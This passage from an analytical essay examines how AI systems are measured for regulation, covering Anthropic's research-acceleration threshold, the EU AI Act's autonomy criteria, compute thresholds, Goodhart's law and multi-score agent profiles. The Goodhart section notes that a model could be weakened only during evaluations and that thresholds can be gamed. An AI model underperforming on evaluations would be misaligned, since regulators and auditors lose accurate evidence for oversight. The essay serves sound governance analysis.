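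A doubling would be a large effect. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reasons that better methods are only one source of progress, alongside computing power. To double overall progress, AI would have to speed up the discovery of better methods two- to threefold. If discovery depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, its rate is proportional to

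√(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, a two- to threefold increase then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The calculation depends on a very simple model of research, but it shows why a company should not compare employees' estimates of their own speedup with a threshold of 2.

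### Meeting the threshold on expectation

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly accelerated its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

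On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's findings that the company had crossed it.

The policy allows either basis. Including expectation makes sense because an index needs several new models before it can show a change in speed, and by then AI may have sped up the next round of research. But an expectation is harder to audit than a measurement. Two honest companies with the same data could declare the threshold met months apart, and a less honest one could choose a date that suited it.

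### Autonomy in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system partly by its ability to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but does not define or measure those levels. The Act explains the phrase as some independence from human involvement and some ability to work without human intervention, which combines granted autonomy with agentic capability.

The Act also mentions autonomy in an annex of criteria for the European Commission to use in deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, a finding that brings extra duties for the model's developer. The criteria include the model's size, training data, computing power, kinds of input and output, and number of users. The annex lists level of autonomy as one of several things to consider when evaluating the model's capabilities, along with its ability to learn new tasks and the tools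 it can use.

Officials can therefore consider an agent's tools and reach without first converting them into points. But a developer cannot work out in advance how much autonomy is too much, and two officials could reasonably disagree about it.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that AI laws in the EU and elsewhere largely assume that larger-scale pretraining is the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to other methods.

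California and New York have since run into a related problem with their frontier AI laws, which both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

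### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. For example, if a government restricts one kind of bank deposit, banks can move their business into kinds the restriction does not cover. Goodhart's law, usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," describes a common result of reactivity.

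Until now, developers have lowered their loss because this produced better models, and nobody had a reason to raise it. Under a cap, they would want the most capable model with the highest reported loss. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but Kaplan lists subtler ones, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding a second training objective. A company might also adopt some of these methods for good technical reasons, which would make it hard to say what counts as cheating.

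Davidmanheim thinks a pretrained model's loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives. Kaplan argues that it is unusually easy to make worse, because customers never see it. Kaplan says a company that wants a lower score on a capability index, by contrast, has to weaken its product or lie. Kaplan is probably right that manipulating the index would hurt a company more, but a company could weaken its model just during evaluations, so a capability index would need auditors too.

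Anthropic's threshold could be manipulated in a different way because it is a ratio. A company could stay below 2 by choosing a baseline period with faster progress, or by keeping saturated benchmarks, on which new models can hardly improve. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which could unintentionally hide some acceleration. There is no public evidence that Anthropic manipulated the index, and the company eventually declared the threshold met. Still, the August report shows how much can depend on wording when an estimate is close to the threshold.

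Goodhart's law applies less directly to autonomy in the AI Act because there is no score to aim for, though a developer could still add a nominal approval step to satisfy officials. Goodhart's law also doesn't explain every problem with thresholds. Kaplan attributes the low computing totals of recent Claude models to rapid progress in algorithms, which companies would have pursued regardless of regulation. A regulator therefore has to keep checking a threshold even if every developer acts in good faith.

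### What makes a number usable as a limit

The legal limit on alcohol in a driver's blood works fairly well because different laboratories get nearly the same result from the same sample, drivers can hardly lower the result without becoming more sober, and researchers have measured how crash risk rises with blood alcohol. The numbers proposed for limiting AI vary widely in how much they share these features.

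| Measure | Comparable between developers | Resistance to gaming | Known link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Not yet, but a shared test set could fix much of this | Weak without auditors | Disputed, even in direction |
| Acceleration on AECI | No, because most of the benchmarks are private | Moderate, but the company chooses the tests and the baseline | Plausible for loss of oversight, but nobody has shown that danger begins at 2 |
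| Training compute | Yes, with agreed rules for counting | Fairly strong for a single training run | Weakening as algorithms improve |
| Autonomy in the AI Act | Depends on officials' judgment | No fixed score to game | Considered case by case |

Comparability matters most when several companies have to stop at the same point, because each will suspect that the rule favours the others. It matters less when a company compares its own models over time, as Anthropic does under its policy. Scores on a capability index, the alternative Kaplan prefers, can also be hard to compare. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra (179.4 to 176.4) may partly reflect the different configurations.

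The hardest thing to show is that the number is linked to harm. Pachocki does not know what models will be able to do at a loss of 0.7, and Larsen and colleagues support a cap anyway because they think AI development should slow down now. That is a coherent reason for a cap, but it does not show that 0.7 is safer than 0.65. A number with such a weak link to harm is easier to defend as a trigger for closer inspection, since a false alarm then takes up some evaluators' time instead of halting a project. METR treats Anthropic's threshold this way, calling it an early warning.

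Inspectors need access to the most important models, which a company may use internally months before the public hears of them. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try Anthropic's unreleased models. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic and OpenAI have now both committed to letting independent evaluators work on their premises with access similar to that of employees. These evaluators could test unreleased models directly.

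## Would a profile of several scores do better than one?

The main alternative to a single score is a profile, a set of scores that are kept separate. A profile can show that an agent is highly skilled but tightly restricted, which a total would hide. But it often doesn't determine which of two systems ranks higher.

### Four scores for an agent

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes "agentic profiles" with four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its surroundings, taking into account how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity is how intricate the agent's goals can be, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. Each dimension has levels from 0 to 5, and the autonomy levels are adapted from SAE's levels of driving automation.

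| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Can only observe | No goal | No task |
| 1 | One automated task | Small effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| 2 | Several automated tasks, with a person ready to take over | Moderate effects in a simulation, or small ones through people | One goal that takes a complex series of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
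| 3 | Most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions | Full control of a simulation, moderate effects through people, or small physical effects | Several subgoals, pursued directly | Several different kinds of task |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Very large effects through people, or moderate physical effects | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most human cognitive tasks |
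| 5 | All tasks, without oversight | Near-full control of physical surroundings | Generates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

They classify four systems, including AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
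| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Separate scores are useful because each one helps in choosing a different safeguard. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, a highly autonomous agent may need continuous monitoring and a human override, while an agent that acts on the physical world needs an assessment of the damage it could do. Goal complexity affects how easily people can check the agent's work. They can compare a document summary with a human-written one, but may not be able to judge a long plan with many trade-offs. Generality helps determine whether rules for one industry are enough.

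A profile describes a particular setup of a system, so the profile can change even when the underlying model does not. Giving a chatbot control of a web browser, for example, raises its efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore suggest reassessing each deployment regularly.

### Rating the tasks as well as the systems

An agentic profile describes the system but not the tasks it will face. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) put systems and tasks on the same scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, whose final version appeared in Nature (Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates how much of one thing a task demands, from 0 for none to 5 or more. Eleven of the scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and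 its volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. METR's measure of difficulty is therefore close to volume, one of the 18 scales.

OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, the agreement between its ratings and those of five people on the research team averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good.

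The team then ran 15 language models on the questions. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than that scale's, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much like METR's 50% time horizon.

This ability is more stable than the percentage of questions a model gets right. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and it correctly answered 62% of the questions used to measure it. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would push the percentage below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same. Unlike a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, its ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

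Comparing a model's abilities with a benchmark's demands can help explain a failure. One small DeepSeek model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, though the makers of both benchmarks describe them as tests of mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands 2 in quantitative reasoning and 1 in logical reasoning, while the demands on OlymMATH Hard are typically around 4 and sometimes 5.

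Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model to predict, from a question's ratings, the chance that the language model would answer correctly. They scored these estimates by AUROC, the probability that a question the language model got right received a higher estimate than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. The estimates scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training data, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the questions' text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on left-out tasks and fell much further on left-out benchmarks.

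Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports that the method predicts performance with about 88% accuracy. That figure is probably the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is not the percentage of predictions that were correct.

Zhou and colleagues also compare their method with a model's average score, which is a weak baseline because it assigns every question the same chance of success and so gets an AUROC of 0.5. A single difficulty rating for each question would be a fairer comparison, and in the 2025 version they found that six of the ratings predicted about as well as the full set. The results are also better evidence for describing tasks in detail than for describing systems in detail, because the predictions used the questions' ratings, not the models' 18 ability scores.

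The method is of little use for measuring autonomy so far. All the questions are text, few of them resemble an agent's work, and none of the scales covers permissions or initiative.

### Whether equal levels mean equal ability

Zhou and colleagues intended each step up a scale to mean that about a tenth as many people could do the task. The same number of people could then do a level 4 attention task as a level 4 knowledge task. But they set the levels by a rule of thumb and left proper calibration to later work.

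Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, attempted that calibration with questions from school assessments and reasoning tests that people had already taken. Because those people did not represent the world's population, the researchers gave language models each question, a description of the people who took it and their success rate, and asked what the rate would be for the whole world. They used the answers to calculate the factor by which success falls from one level to the next. Cubing that factor gives how much rarer success becomes between level 1 and level 4.

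| Scale | Factor per step | Fall in success from level 1 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about 33,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | about 4,900-fold |
| Original assumption for every scale | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| Metacognition (judging one's own knowledge and reasoning) | 6.7 | about 300-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 130-fold |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | almost none |

If these estimates are right, a chart of a model's 18 abilities can be misleading. A model at level 4 in both volume and knowledge would look balanced, although going from level 1 to level 4 is a much bigger step in volume than in knowledge. The comprehension scale would hardly track human difficulty.

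The estimates are rough, though. To check the language models, Romero and colleagues had them infer a full sample's success rates from those of a subgroup. On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, it was 12 to 16 points, and the correlation with the true rates was about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' own unadjusted rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so by that measure the language models made the estimates worse. Nobody can run the same check for the whole world, because no test has a worldwide sample. The exact factors are therefore doubtful, but they differ so much that averaging levels across the scales would be hard to justify.

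### Dimensions that are still mixtures

Splitting one score into several helps less if each new score also merges unlike things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels combine what a system can do with how much direction it receives. A capable coding agent that must ask before every command could be placed at level 3 or higher based on its ability, but at level 1 based on its settings. Their goal complexity scale mostly measures difficulty, but its top level adds something close to self-initiation.

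Efficacy itself combines two scores. If an agent that can do more than observe gets 1 to 3 points for the size of its effects and 1 to 3 for its environment (simulated, mediated by people, or physical), adding the two and subtracting 1 gives its efficacy level. An agent with full control of a simulation therefore gets the same level, 3, as a robot that can make small changes to a real room. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the relative weights of the environments may need adjusting, and offer the levels only as a rough guide.

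The same thing happens in a much larger collection, the Agent Compendium, a public website introduced by Lassiter and Bent in September 2026. They sort tests of agents under their five dimensions, placing generality and running costs under learning and adaptation, and measures of harm and rule-breaking under autonomy. This is a reasonable way to help researchers find a test, but anyone who turned each heading into one score would be rating an agent's autonomy partly by how much harm it did.

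Sorting the tests also shows which ones are missing. Lassiter and Bent found no standard measures of how well different kinds of agent navigate an environment, and they call for benchmarks of whether agents keep track of their situation and use their memories over time. They also point out that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base their generality levels on how many tasks an agent has mastered but don't define mastery. One remedy would be to borrow from behavioural research, where a learner has to reach a set accuracy a set number of times. A profile makes a missing test visible, whereas most readers could overlook an ability left out of an index.

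### Pairs that nobody can rank

Without weights, one profile ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This is called a partial order because it can leave pairs unranked. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and the Waymo car ranks above AlphaGo. The other three pairs among these four systems are unranked. ChatGPT-3.5, for instance, is more general than AlphaGo but less autonomous.

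Adding dimensions makes systems harder to rank. If the dimensions were unrelated and ties never happened, one system would beat the other on all four dimensions in one of every 8 pairs, and on all 18 of Zhou and colleagues' scales in one of every 131,072. Real abilities tend to rise together, so many more pairs can be ranked in practice. Still, Microsoft reports that newer models generally outperform older ones, but not on every ability.

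Measurement error will cause some of these reversals. Suppose one model is truly better on all 18 scales, but measurement error has a 5% chance of making it look worse on each one. If the errors are independent, the model will look worse on at least one scale 60% of the time.

### One decision under three rules

Leaving two systems unranked may describe them most accurately, but it does not help an official who has to choose between them. For example, a regulator with only the published profiles might have to decide whether to inspect Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the Waymo car first.

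| Rule | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Waymo car | Inspect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four levels | 3.25 | 3.5 | Waymo car |
| Lowest of the four levels | 3 | 2 | Claude |
| At least 3 on both autonomy and efficacy | Yes | Yes | Both |

Averaging the scores makes sense if every property adds to the risk. Taking the lowest level makes sense if a system is only as dangerous as its most limited property allows. For example, a car that can only drive cannot tamper with bank accounts. Separate thresholds suit a regulator who cares about two properties and does not want a low score on one to offset a high score on the other.

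A profile avoids weighting the scores, but a regulator has to weigh them against each other to choose a rule. Claude trails the car by one level on autonomy and one on efficacy, and leads by one on generality. A weighted average would therefore put Claude first only if generality outweighed the other two combined. Setting thresholds involves similar judgments. If the regulator raised the efficacy threshold to 4, only the car would qualify. If it instead added a generality threshold of 3, only Claude would.

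The rules also assume different things about the scales. Averaging, as with Presgraves's scores, assumes equal steps between levels. Taking the lowest level assumes that a 3 on one dimension matches a 3 on another. Thresholds require only that the levels within each dimension are in the right order, which is all that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions provide. Thresholds are therefore the easiest of the three to defend, but a one-level difference can decide whether an agent is inspected. An agent at level 3 on both autonomy and efficacy would be inspected, but one at level 2 on autonomy and level 5 on efficacy would not.

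### More scores to choose from

A developer with many scores can advertise the flattering ones. Lassiter and Bent list ten measures of tool use from one benchmark, MultiCAT-Bench, including precision, the share of an agent's tool calls that were correct, and recall, the share of the necessary calls that it made correctly.

| Agent | Calls made | Correct calls | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
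| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| Eager | 15 | 9 | 60% | 90% |

Each developer could truthfully report a score of at least 90% and a clear lead over the other. The maker of a single index also chooses the benchmarks and weights, but those choices apply to every system in the ranking. A buyer or regulator who wants profiles can get some of the same protection by naming the measures before the tests and requiring developers to publish all of them.

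### When one number is enough

One number is usually enough for questions about averages. A researcher can use it to follow progress on one kind of work, or a buyer to draw up a shortlist. Zhu's analysis of 12 benchmarks supports this, since a plain average predicted work-related scores almost as well as three factors did. One number is also enough when a system leads on every dimension that matters, because any positive weights will rank it first.

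A single index is not enough to predict success on a particular job, as the DeepSeek model's results on two mathematics benchmarks show. An owner also cannot use it to determine which safeguards an agent needs, or to settle a decision in which one property is a requirement. A company that wants an agent to issue refunds could use an index to choose three candidates, then compare their abilities with the demands of its own refund cases. It would still have to decide separately how much money the agent may send without a person's approval.
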